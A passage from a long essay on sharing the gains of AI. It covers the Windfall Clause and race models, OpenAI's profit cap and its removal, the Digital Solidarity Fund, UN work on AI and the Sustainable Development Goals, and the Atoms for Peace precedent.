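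Their standard case has two firms, enmity of 0.5, and capabilities that range from 0 to 2. Without a clause, their formulas give about a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm. If both pledge the entire prize, neither gains by racing, so both choose full safety. Each firm's payoff is then 1 minus its donation enmity, so signing raises their expected payoffs as long as they consider the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. Adding firms or raising enmity makes the race more dangerous, which makes signing more attractive.

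This is a neat result, but it depends on a pledge far larger than anyone had proposed. Under the 2020 function, a firm earning 2% of gross world product would give about 10%. In the standard case, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a 10% pledge lowers the chance of disaster from 23% to 22%.

Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to back out of a clause once they learned who was ahead. They show that a clause agreed at that stage can help everyone if the race is close. For example, if a firm with a lead of 0.25 pledges 62.5% of the prize, it can choose to be completely safe, and its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while its rival's rises from 0.25 to 0.56. A leader is often worse off, however, under a clause that was agreed before the firms knew who was ahead and that takes the whole prize. With a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under such a clause. It would get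 more without the clause whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time in the standard case. Bova and colleagues say that leaders would want to weaken a strong early clause but would still prefer it to none, yet their equations support that preference only when the race is tight. A firm that is well ahead would prefer no clause, so somebody would have to enforce its pledge, and the model assumes that somebody can.

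Another assumption is that all firms view the donations the same way. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post from March 2023, Larks argued that in practice the winner's chief executive would control the donations. A founder who owns 10% of a company has a personal claim on 10% of its profits. If half the profits go to good causes of the founder's choosing, the personal share falls to 5%, but the founder directs another 50%. Someone with strong political views might prefer this. The Clause would also make losing worse, since a rival could spend trillions on causes the loser detested. Larks concluded that the Clause would probably speed up the race.

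A commenter objected that the firm controls none of the distributors in the report. Larks replied that no firm, as far as Larks knew, had signed a clause and set up a binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of say over any trust they set up. The report gives this worry some support. O'Keefe and colleagues list influence over how the money is spent as one way to win companies over, and AI firms have seats on the Oversight Body of the AI for Good Fund. Larks proposed fixing the beneficiaries in advance and making them the same for every firm. That would remove most of the problem, but it would require settling the hardest question, who gets the money, before anyone signs.

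### OpenAI's profit cap

The nearest thing to a real windfall clause was OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a company that capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get any returns above the cap. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent and a possible model for other firms.

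It lasted six years. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After a review of more than a year, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, declined to object to a revised plan, which OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would remain in control and hold shares worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reached a certain valuation. *November update*, by critics at Not For Private Gain, described that control as much narrower than before because, in their reading, the charitable mission now comes ahead of profit only in decisions about safety and security.

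OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the change let OpenAI raise money like other large technology firms, and that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion without it. Keeping the promise could therefore have cost OpenAI $10 billion in investment, far more than a promise about a remote possibility is supposed to cost.

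The new arrangement may not be worse for humanity in every future. The Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $500 billion. Under the windfall function of 2020, any company with profits below about 13% of gross world product would owe a smaller share than that. The Foundation can also use its wealth now, and Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reports that it set aside $25 billion for medical research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. But its percentage can shrink as OpenAI issues new shares, and investors may now keep their share of the gains without limit, whereas under the old rules any gains beyond their hundredfold return would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI therefore gave up the cap's protection in the extreme case for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause.

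The episode also shows why the report favored a separate distributor. OpenAI's nonprofit both controlled the company and was due to receive its excess profits, so no outsider had a contract to enforce. Oversight was left to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice explained that, under state law, Attorney General Jennings represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". She was more active than the report's low opinion of attorneys general would suggest, and the nonprofit kept its control, but OpenAI still removed the profit cap.

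### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust began as a sketch in an appendix, and an organisation now has that name. Early descriptions are close to the sketch. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes a body that would manage the money from a windfall clause on behalf of all humanity, paying a basic income to the poorest people first and then steadily raising the income floor. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* gives the aim as a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

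The organisation has since turned to advising governments. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, spent two decades working between government and technology. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organisation a "policy accelerator". It works on job losses, concentrated wealth and the danger that governments will lose tax revenue as income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers policymakers a starting point for planning and says that most governments have barely begun to think about these problems.

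Some of the Windfall Trust's partners have been involved since the beginning. When O'Keefe and colleagues published the Clause, they planned to discuss it further with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day workshop it held with the Trust in Washington, where 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations worked through two possible futures and looked for steps that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* lists the Trust's national working groups among its policy projects.

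The original idea survives in *The Missing Institution*, where Yelizarova argues for a global dividend that would share concentrated AI wealth with everyone. But the Trust now works mostly with governments, which can tax a windfall whether or not any company has promised to give it away.

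## The Digital Solidarity Fund and the information-society summits

Fifteen years before the Windfall Clause, a few cities and governments set up the Digital Solidarity Fund, which they hoped to finance with a percentage of ordinary computer and software sales. Contributions could therefore begin without waiting for a breakthrough. Most of the money would go to poor countries.

The United Nations already had a vague goal for sharing the benefits of technology. Under the eighth Millennium Development Goal, on partnership between rich and poor countries, governments committed to working with the private sector to "make available the benefits of new technologies", especially information and communications. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, helped track progress. Its *ICTs and the Millennium Development Goals* lists this commitment as target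 18, which became target 8.F when the UN revised its list in 2007.

The United Nations (2011) acknowledged that the goal set no numerical target for this promise. Statisticians counted telephone lines and mobile subscriptions per 100 people. These figures showed how far technology had spread but not how much anyone had shared, since subscriptions also rise when people buy phones with their own money. The article *The Millennium Development Goals* calls this the most imprecise target of all because it doesn't specify which technologies should reach whom. The target also didn't specify who should pay.

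### The dispute over who should pay

Governments took up that question at the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. At the time, 19% of the world's people accounted for 91% of internet access, according to *Financing the Information Society in the South* (Accuosto and Johnson, 2004), a paper for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups.

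Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, told a preparatory meeting in February 2003 that the North should transfer resources to the South in a spirit of "digital solidarity". By December, Senegal had a detailed plan under which buyers or sellers would voluntarily give a dollar for each personal computer, piece of software or network device sold, and a US cent on the use of international communications. A council of 15, with equal numbers from government, business and civil society, would manage the money and publish its accounts online.

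African governments, Brazil, India, China and most other developing countries supported the plan. The United States, the European Union and Japan strongly opposed it. American officials wanted to use existing sources of finance and open African markets to private investors. The business associations at the summit asked governments to delete every mention of the fund, arguing that it could never replace private investment, which needed competition and sensible regulation.

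The businesses were right that most of the money would come from private investment. Rey-Moreno, Greene and Jensen (2024) describe a massive flow of private capital into telecommunications over the following 20 years. But they point out that operators still haven't achieved universal access, even for basic phone calls, because remote villages have too few customers to justify the cost of serving them.

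Technology companies preferred to choose their own gifts. During the Geneva summit, Cisco, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard announced partnerships worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Wade's fund would ever raise. Accuosto and Johnson note that most of this was equipment and software for education centres, which they saw as a way to create loyal customers. An African free-software group feared that such deals would hurt local programmers. A gift from a technology's owner can still be useful, but the owner may choose whatever is best for its future sales.

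The argument nearly caused the summit to fail. Wade hinted that developing countries might walk out, as they had at trade talks in Cancún a few months earlier. Governments eventually recorded in their declaration that some of them wanted a fund and others wanted to study the idea, and they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a task force.

Rather than wait for it, Wade and his allies founded the Digital Solidarity Fund on the last day of the Geneva summit, together with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the province of Turin. According to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*, the two cities and Senegal together contributed about €1 million. In February 2005, according to UN News' *Preparations for UN information summit move ahead with agreement on development fund* (2005), delegates preparing for Tunis agreed on a voluntary fund, and it opened in Geneva on March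 14. In Tunis, governments formally welcomed it as a voluntary addition to existing sources of money.

### One percent of a contract

The founders replaced Wade's dollar per computer with the "Geneva Principle". A public authority that adopted it would put a "digital solidarity clause" into every call for bids for digital equipment or services. The winning bidder would pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund, out of its profit margin.

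If a city buys computers for 500,000 Swiss francs, the supplier owes the fund 5,000 francs. That is a tenth of the supplier's profit if it expected to make 50,000 francs on the deal, and half if it expected to make 10,000. It owes the same amount even if it makes a loss. Under the windfall function of 2020, by contrast, a firm owes nothing until its profits are enormous.

The supplier might not bear the cost, though. Every bidder faces the same clause, so all of them can raise their prices a little. If a supplier bids 505,050 francs instead of 500,000, it still has 500,000 left after paying the levy, and the city's taxpayers have financed the fund.

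According to *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017), supporters of the levy called it an investment in future markets rather than a tax or a gift. Contributors also earned the right to use a "Digital Solidarity" label. But a company that helped connect a village in Mali had no assurance that the villagers would later buy from it rather than from a competitor that had paid nothing. Even a company that believed in those future markets therefore had reason to let others pay to develop them.

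Public authorities could choose whether to include the clause in their contracts, but once it was included, the supplier had to pay. Few authorities seem to have included it. The city of Geneva applied the clause from January 1, 2005, and ITU's account from that year lists only one other authority that had promised to follow, the small Swiss town of Delémont.

Most of the fund's money therefore probably came from gifts. South Centre's *Digital Solidarity Fund* (2017) lists 21 funding members, including ten states and ten local authorities. The initial payments and pledges that ITU lists from around the launch add up to about €5 million. Daniel Pimienta, who represented Latin American and Caribbean civil society on the fund's board, put the total at about €6 million in an April 2009 message reproduced in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (Geiger, 2009). If the donors kept their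 promises, the 1% clause can't have raised much.

Kapya and Jaston give a lower estimate of $6.4 million for the fund's whole life; Pimienta's €6 million was worth nearly $8 million at the time. Neither figure comes from an audit. Both are tiny next to what African operators had recently lost when the rules for sharing revenue from international calls changed. The older rules had favoured developing countries, and a civil society group at the summit estimated that the change had cost African operators nearly $2 billion a year.

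In its early days, the fund depended heavily on poor countries, although it was intended to move money to them from rich ones. ITU names eight national governments that gave or pledged money in that period, and seven of them were African. Nigeria gave €500,000 and France €300,000.

### Why the fund closed

By late 2008 the fund's leaders had fallen out. Pimienta reported that its new president and Wade no longer believed the 1% principle could work. They wanted to move the fund to Africa and have it manage development projects. After a stormy meeting in Lyon, members met again in Bamako on January 27, 2009, and ordered an audit. By April the audit had apparently not begun, and the fund was running out of cash.

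The fund closed in 2009, though the exact date is uncertain. Kapya and Jaston cite an online petition that dates the closure of its secretariat to January 26, the day before the Bamako meeting. In April, Pimienta was still asking for help to save the fund.

In a reply to Pimienta, Charles Geiger of the UN's trade and development agency blamed the decision to set up a private foundation in Geneva and pay Swiss salaries. He wrote that the staff had spent a lot on administration and on promoting the 1% principle, without much success. Kapya and Jaston put more weight on the refusal of most Northern countries, the largest buyers of digital equipment, to join a non-binding scheme.

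Both explanations are plausible, but the lack of participants seems more fundamental. An office in Dakar would have cost less to run, but the fund would still have needed large buyers to adopt the clause. The most important buyers were in countries that had opposed the fund from the start. Those countries could welcome the fund in Tunis at no cost, but adopting the clause would have immediately cost them or their suppliers money.

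Bostrom's argument from ignorance did not apply here, because everyone at the summit already knew which countries bought the most computers. The levy was small enough for rich countries to afford easily, but that alone gave them no reason to join.

More participants would have raised more money, but 1% of public contracts would still not have been enough to connect the world. ITU estimated in 2020 that universal broadband by 2030 would require about $428 billion. Raising that much would have meant applying the clause to nearly $43 trillion of purchases.

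Many governments require domestic telephone and internet companies to pay a small proportion of their revenue into a universal service fund, which subsidises connections in places that would otherwise be unprofitable. Rey-Moreno and colleagues report that about 42% of ITU's member states had such a fund in 2021. A compulsory levy solves the problem of participation, at least within one country, but these funds have often left money unspent or wasted it on services that few people used.

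### Why equipment was not enough

People in digital development had been learning this from failed telecentres. Marais (2011), drawing on Heeks's history of the field, describes how those failures made sustainability, scalability and evaluation the new watchwords.

When telecentres failed, the causes were often mundane. A donor can pay for a computer once, but somebody has to keep paying for electricity, repairs, an internet connection and a person to run the place. If the grant ends and the villagers can't afford the fees, the telecentre closes. Even a working computer is of little use to a farmer who can't read the language on the screen or finds nothing about local crops and prices.

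Accuosto and Johnson had warned during the summit process that equipment was useless to people without the literacy and training to use it. They complained that governments were mainly discussing how to pay for infrastructure, and called for detailed studies of what communities needed. Wade's plan did set aside money for training and for discouraging skilled people from emigrating, but the argument over who should pay got most of the attention.

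Heeks thought the mistake lay in how agencies saw the poor. The first generation of projects started from what suppliers had to offer and treated poor people largely as passive consumers, but a free computer may do very little for someone who had no say in what it was for. Heeks wanted the next generation of projects to start from what poor people asked for, and to recognise that they could produce digital content and invent things themselves.

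Heeks (2010) argued that repeating the usual call for more evaluation would not be enough, because the motives and structures behind evaluation also had to change. This is plausible, since an agency that has already announced a success has little to gain from a study that might contradict it, and the people who could learn most from the study may work elsewhere.

In 2023, the mobile industry association GSMA found that 5% of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage and another 38% lived within it but did not use it, according to Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*. Extending coverage to everyone would therefore reach less than an eighth of the people who don't use mobile broadband.

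It would be wrong to conclude that money no longer matters. Rey-Moreno and colleagues note that rural customers often have access only to mobile plans with data limits, at prices most of them can't afford. A person may live near a phone mast and still be offline because of poverty, and teaching that person digital skills won't pay the bill. (Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that poor countries would face many of the same obstacles in using advanced AI.)

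### The twenty-year review

Governments argued over finance again when the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results in December 2025. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) describes a familiar division. The G77, a large group of developing countries, wanted new sources of finance for digital infrastructure and skills. The United States opposed creating any, and the European Union wanted to make better use of existing ones.

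Governments adopted the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, by consensus on December 17. They recognised that a lack of skills and institutions was a major barrier, and called for more support for online content suited to local needs. They accepted Heeks's point about skills and content more readily than Wade's about money. They created no new fund, and instead invited ITU to set up an internal task force "within existing resources" to study the gaps in finance and recommend improvements.

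APC proposed that a task force on digital finance consider contributions modelled on the 1% levy, along with taxes on technology companies and digital transactions. Taxes would avoid the Digital Solidarity Fund's main weakness, but only if governments agreed to impose them and send some of the money abroad. Governments have refused similar commitments since 2003.

ITU's *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development* lists members from UN agencies and bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD. The task force is due to report in 2027. Its members can make recommendations but can't commit any government's money. In APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, the lead author of an earlier UN report for the review calls the 2025 resolution "largely rhetorical and aspirational" and adds that nothing stronger was feasible.

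## AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, 2015 to 2022

Governments did not mention AI in the Sustainable Development Goals they adopted in September 2015, but they did promise to spread technology more widely. The UN later built its work on AI around those promises. Four of the 169 targets are most relevant here, and each has an official indicator, the statistic that the UN uses to judge progress.

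| Target | What governments promised | What the UN measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9.c | To increase access to digital technology greatly, and strive for universal, affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020 | Share of people within range of a mobile network |
| 17.6 | To cooperate on science and technology and share knowledge on mutually agreed terms, partly through a new global mechanism | Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people |
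| 17.7 | To spread environmentally sound technologies to developing countries on favourable terms, as mutually agreed | Money for developing countries to promote such technologies |
| 17.8 | To get a technology bank for the least developed countries working by 2017, and increase the use of digital technology | Share of people using the internet |

The targets are worded cautiously. Under targets 17.6 and 17.7, a company or country that owns something valuable can decline to share it, because both sides must agree on the terms. Target 9.c names a group of countries and a date, but governments only promised to "strive" for universal access. Its indicator also overstates progress, because it counts people within range of a network even if they have never been online.

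Governments set up the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, the global mechanism named in target 17.6, to help developing countries find and use technology for the goals. It consists of an annual forum, an online platform and a team from UN agencies. Governments told the team to draw on existing resources, so it could put a ministry in touch with a supplier but couldn't pay the supplier.

The technology bank opened in Gebze, Turkey, in June 2018, about six months late, and relied on voluntary contributions. Turkey pledged $2 million a year for five years, or about $43,000 a year for each of the 47 countries that the UN then classed as least developed. That might pay for an adviser in each country, but not for much technology.

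### AI for Good and the UN documents

AI became part of this agenda in June 2017, when ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with other UN agencies and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology. The organisers wanted to bring together AI researchers and people who worked on poverty, health and the environment to find practical uses of AI that would advance the SDGs. At the 2018 summit, teams proposed projects in areas such as health care and satellite image analysis. ITU and the World Health Organization then set up a group to work out how to test AI tools for health.

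Such meetings can help health ministries learn what AI systems can do and programmers learn what clinics need. But the companies that attended had no obligation to do anything afterwards, and promising pilots still needed funding. The AI for Good Fund that O'Keefe and colleagues outlined in 2020 would have provided that funding, but only if a firm first made a windfall.

In September 2018, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a strategy on new technologies that was mostly a plan for the UN itself. Guterres committed UN agencies to learning more about technologies such as AI, hosting discussions about them and helping governments develop expertise, all within the agencies' existing mandates. The strategy created no duty for the technology's owners, because a Secretary-General can't tax companies or spend governments' money.

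Guterres had also convened a panel on digital cooperation, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In June 2019 the panel recommended that every adult should have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, along with digital financial and health services. It also proposed an alliance to share open software and data, and help desks for governments that lacked expertise. Its recommendations were advisory. Governments had already set a 2020 deadline for universal access in the least developed countries.

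A year later, Guterres's roadmap for digital cooperation adopted the goal of connecting everyone by 2030. The roadmap supported Giga, a project by ITU and the children's agency UNICEF to connect every school to the internet, and promised to bring investors together to work on finance. Guterres observed that developing countries were largely missing from the most prominent forums on AI. He planned an advisory body that would include them, but did not appoint it until 2023. The roadmap gave some existing projects more prominence but did not oblige any government or company to pay for them.

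UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, went furthest in its recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. They agreed that the most technologically advanced countries had a responsibility to show solidarity with the least advanced, and that access to AI and participation in developing it should contribute to a fairer world. They also called on one another to support international cooperation with expertise, funding, data and infrastructure, and to include poorer countries in discussions of how to govern AI.

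This is close to a principle of benefit sharing between states. It has no threshold, so a country doesn't have to become very rich before the principle applies, and it covers skills and participation as well as money. But a UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding. Members have to report on what they have done, but the text sets no amount for them to give. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not take part in the vote.

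### Counting targets

While the UN was making these plans, researchers were trying to assess how much AI could help with the goals. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) found published evidence that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets and could hinder 59. An earlier version (2019) had put the numbers at 128 and 58.

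The ten authors acted as the experts. For each goal, one or more of them searched for evidence and judged whether AI might help or hinder each target. Another author who had not taken part in that analysis then reviewed it, and they discussed the results until they agreed. They accepted real-world studies, laboratory studies, reports from bodies such as the UN and documented commercial uses. One study was enough to record a link, although they cited several for nearly all targets. They defined AI broadly enough to include weather forecasting and face recognition.

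The experts came from many disciplines, but all worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or New Zealand. According to the list of roles in the 2019 version, Vinuesa, from a fluid mechanics centre in Stockholm, made the first assessment of the goal on poverty, and a specialist in interaction design reviewed it. The experts may have judged the published studies well, but they were less well placed to notice problems that nobody had yet published.

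The two totals add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must appear in both. One of them is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. AI can help locate poor areas from satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications people need for a job. The study counted the first effect as a benefit and the second as a harm. Because its method counts links and ignores their size, it would record one of each kind even if AI made poverty maps only slightly more accurate and put ten million people out of work.

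Vinuesa and colleagues weighted studies by the quality of their evidence: 1 for strong data and results that could apply widely, 0.75 for data with more limited application, 0.5 for anecdotal studies and 0.25 for theory or speculation. For each target, they used the highest weight for helping and the highest for hindering. The share of targets that AI might help then fell from 79% to 71%, and the share it might hinder fell from 35% to 23%. The weights measure how well researchers have studied a link, so the lower figure for hindrance does not show that the harms are smaller. A large harm that develops slowly may be the hardest to study.

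The authors expected researchers and companies to favour positive results, and noted that many of the encouraging studies relied on laboratory work, prototypes or small datasets. They found only a handful of examples addressing the SDGs in countries without strong AI research. Commercial interests could make this worse, because investors may ignore a project that would help many poor people but earn little.

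A count of targets also doesn't show who gains. Better farm machinery might raise a country's harvest while small farmers, who can't afford it, fall behind large ones. Vinuesa and colleagues used a similar example and warned that AI could widen inequality both within and between countries. They urged developers to understand each region closely instead of simply transferring systems from rich countries. Heeks had made a similar argument about computers.

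*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a later systematic review, directly linked 44.4% of the uses it identified to the goal on industry and innovation, and 27.2% to the goal on health. It directly linked none to the goals on poverty, gender equality, water or energy, although Vinuesa and colleagues had found that AI could help with every target under the poverty goal. The two results are compatible, because a tool for industry may reduce poverty indirectly. But the difference between possible and actual uses is a good reason not to treat the 134 targets that AI could help with as a measure of progress.

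The numbers still spread. IISD's *Event Highlights Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Enabling SDGs* reports that ITU used them to introduce an AI for Good event with 40 UN partners in February 2023. The claim that "AI can enable 134 targets" is easy to remember but can easily be mistaken for a forecast.

The study also connects the development agenda to the people who worried about superintelligence. One of its authors was the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar meeting. The paper calls for more research on AI safety and mentions the institute's work on shared principles. But the connection is limited. Tegmark reviewed and edited the 2019 version but did not assess any of the goals, and neither version proposes that AI companies share their profits.

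### The price of cheap labour

Vinuesa and colleagues treated inequality as one of many side effects of AI, but the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, saw it as the main problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they asked what would happen to countries that sell cheap labour to the rest of the world if machines made that labour less valuable.

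In their simplest model, the world produces goods with capital, K, and labour, L. Total output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. A poor country owns no capital and uses its labour to make goods such as textiles, which it exports to pay for food and other imports. Automation raises α because capital takes over some of the work.

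This pushes wages up by raising total output, but pushes them down by reducing workers' share of it. Suppose the world has twice as much capital as labour, in the model's units, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises by 7% but wages fall by 11%. The poor country's income also falls by 11%, since it has only labour to sell, while the owners of capital earn 34% more. If the world had ten times as much capital as labour, the same change would raise output by 26% and wages by 5%. In general, a small increase in α lowers wages if K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4.

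The loss may not last, because higher returns encourage people to accumulate more capital, which lets workers produce more. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers would normally be better off in the long run if production needs only capital and one kind of labour. This is no longer assured if production also needs scarce land or skilled workers, because landowners or skilled workers may take all of the gain. A textile worker who is already close to subsistence also can't wait decades for wages to recover.

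Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers so that everyone gains, but no comparable system exists across borders. Korinek and Stiglitz feared that a few "superstar countries" would collect most of the profits from AI, much as a few large companies dominate digital markets. Poor countries might also find it harder to catch up, because they had long benefited from basic research that rich governments paid for and anyone could use, whereas private companies could keep advances in AI to themselves.

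The conclusion depends on what kind of AI people build. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss tools that make workers more useful, as microscopes did, and note that automating one task in a job need not eliminate the job. The forecasts they cite for the share of jobs at risk range from 9% to almost half. They consider large-scale replacement of labour fairly likely, but argue that even a 10% chance would justify close attention, because a society that can absorb a small shift in income might not survive a huge one intact.

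The Windfall Clause makes a similar argument for preparing for an outcome that cannot be predicted. Korinek and Stiglitz even discuss machines that improve their own design until human labour is worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Their paper brought the windfall tradition's concern with enormous gains into development economics. There is some evidence of contact between the two, since the Centre for the Governance of AI, where O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the Windfall Clause report, lists Korinek and Stiglitz's paper on its website. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) later took up some of the same ideas in an International Monetary Fund working paper.

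Korinek and Stiglitz proposed different remedies, which did not depend on a company's promise. They wanted international tax rules that would let poor countries tax digital transactions within their borders, stronger competition policy, and intellectual property rules that suited poor countries better. At home, those countries could invest in education and infrastructure and look for growth in farming and services. These measures would take effect at ordinary levels of profit, but most of the international ones need the agreement of the countries that benefit from the present rules.

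So far, the official figures don't show the reversal that Korinek and Stiglitz feared. According to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, labour's share of world output fell only from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025, and it rose modestly in the least developed countries. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 14.3% to 13.7%. AI may have had little to do with either change, and a sharper one could still come after 2025, when the figures end.

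### The decolonial objection

Some critics thought that sharing the gains more widely would not address a deeper problem. One of the best-known statements of this view was *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind). The paper argued that colonial power relations had survived the end of colonial rule, and that AI could reproduce them.

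They call this survival "coloniality". They analyse it partly by distinguishing a metropole, where power is concentrated, from a periphery, which has less say over the rules it lives under, as with an empire's capital and its colonies. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that technology companies could be described as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. On this view, a company might give a poor country free access to an AI system and still decide what the system is for, whose data it uses and which mistakes matter.

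They illustrate the danger with an American health-care algorithm. Its designers used the past cost of each patient's care as a guide to who needed extra care. The algorithm then turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white ones, which could happen without anyone intending it. The people who chose the measure had given more weight to costs than to existing inequalities, and the patients it harmed had no part in the choice.

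Mohamed and colleagues also criticised the Asilomar principles for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI. They thought the principles neglected whose values AI would represent and how existing inequality would affect the distribution of its benefits and risks. This is a little harsh, since two of the principles call for shared benefits and shared prosperity. But the complaint is essentially about power, and neither principle gives any to the people who would receive those benefits.

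The same complaint applies to much of AI for Good. A project can advance an SDG while a foreign company chooses the problem, owns the system and leaves when the grant ends. Mohamed and colleagues wanted AI researchers to examine their own assumptions, learn from people at the periphery and build political communities with them. Development writers had reached a similar conclusion, starting from the practical question of why nobody used the computers in failed telecentres.

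Mohamed and colleagues acknowledged that dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed can oversimplify people's lives, and that academics should be wary of speaking for others. In practice, giving people a say also doesn't pay for electricity or computing power, and some communities may reasonably prefer a useful foreign system now to a locally controlled one much later. The objection is strongest as a demand that these communities make that choice themselves.

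### The goals in 2026

With four years left, the world is far behind on most of the SDGs. The United Nations could assess trends for 139 of the 169 targets. Of those, 15% are on track or already met, and another 21% show moderate progress. Almost half are moving too slowly or not at all, and 15% are further from being met than in 2015.

The money that voluntary promises depend on has also shrunk. Official aid fell by 23.1% to $174.3 billion in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The United States accounted for three quarters of the decline, and the UN expects a further fall in 2026.

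Progress on internet access has been much better. The share of people online rose from 40% in 2015 to 74% in 2025, and ITU (2026) estimates that it is now 76%, or 6.3 billion people. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

Target 9.c was meant to connect the least developed countries by 2020. In 2025, 88% of people in those countries lived within reach of mobile broadband, but only 34% were online. Price is part of the reason, since a basic mobile data plan there typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times ITU's affordability target.

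## The nuclear bargain as a model for sharing AI

Neither tradition had found a way to make owners share a technology they would rather keep. The Windfall Clause depended on firms signing early, and the UN's development goals depended on goodwill. Arms control gave owners another reason to share, because recipients give something up in return. Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear technology have helped others to use it peacefully, and they have become firmer in demanding that those countries forgo nuclear weapons. Allan Dafoe and the political scientist Robert Trager had both studied this exchange before they helped write the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues.

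### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan went much further than an exchange. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose expert advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March 1946 the committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's supply of bomb material and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unusable in weapons, which the experts wrongly thought was possible. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

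The committee also considered what would happen if the arrangement collapsed. The Authority would spread its plants among different countries, so that no country would be left with all of them. States could then join without fearing that a breakdown would leave them defenceless.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a tougher version that June. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promise swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States had given up much. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, which in practice meant that the Americans would disarm first.

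In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and within another ten years the world had more than 10,000 warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can win serious support for radical plans, though the support may be shallow and some of it cynical. They think this plan faced so many obstacles that it would probably have failed anyway. They also give reasons to be careful with the comparison to AI. Private companies lead the development of AI, much of the science is public, and a new AI system is harder to detect than a nuclear test. More warheads also add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but there is no known level at which more capable AI would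 stop being useful.

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 made a less ambitious proposal, under which the United States would keep its weapons and share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 and has had two roles ever since. According to Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, it helps countries with civil nuclear technology and also runs safeguards, the checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. Roberts points out that it is unclear which role should come first. An agency that promotes reactors may be reluctant to offend the governments buying them.

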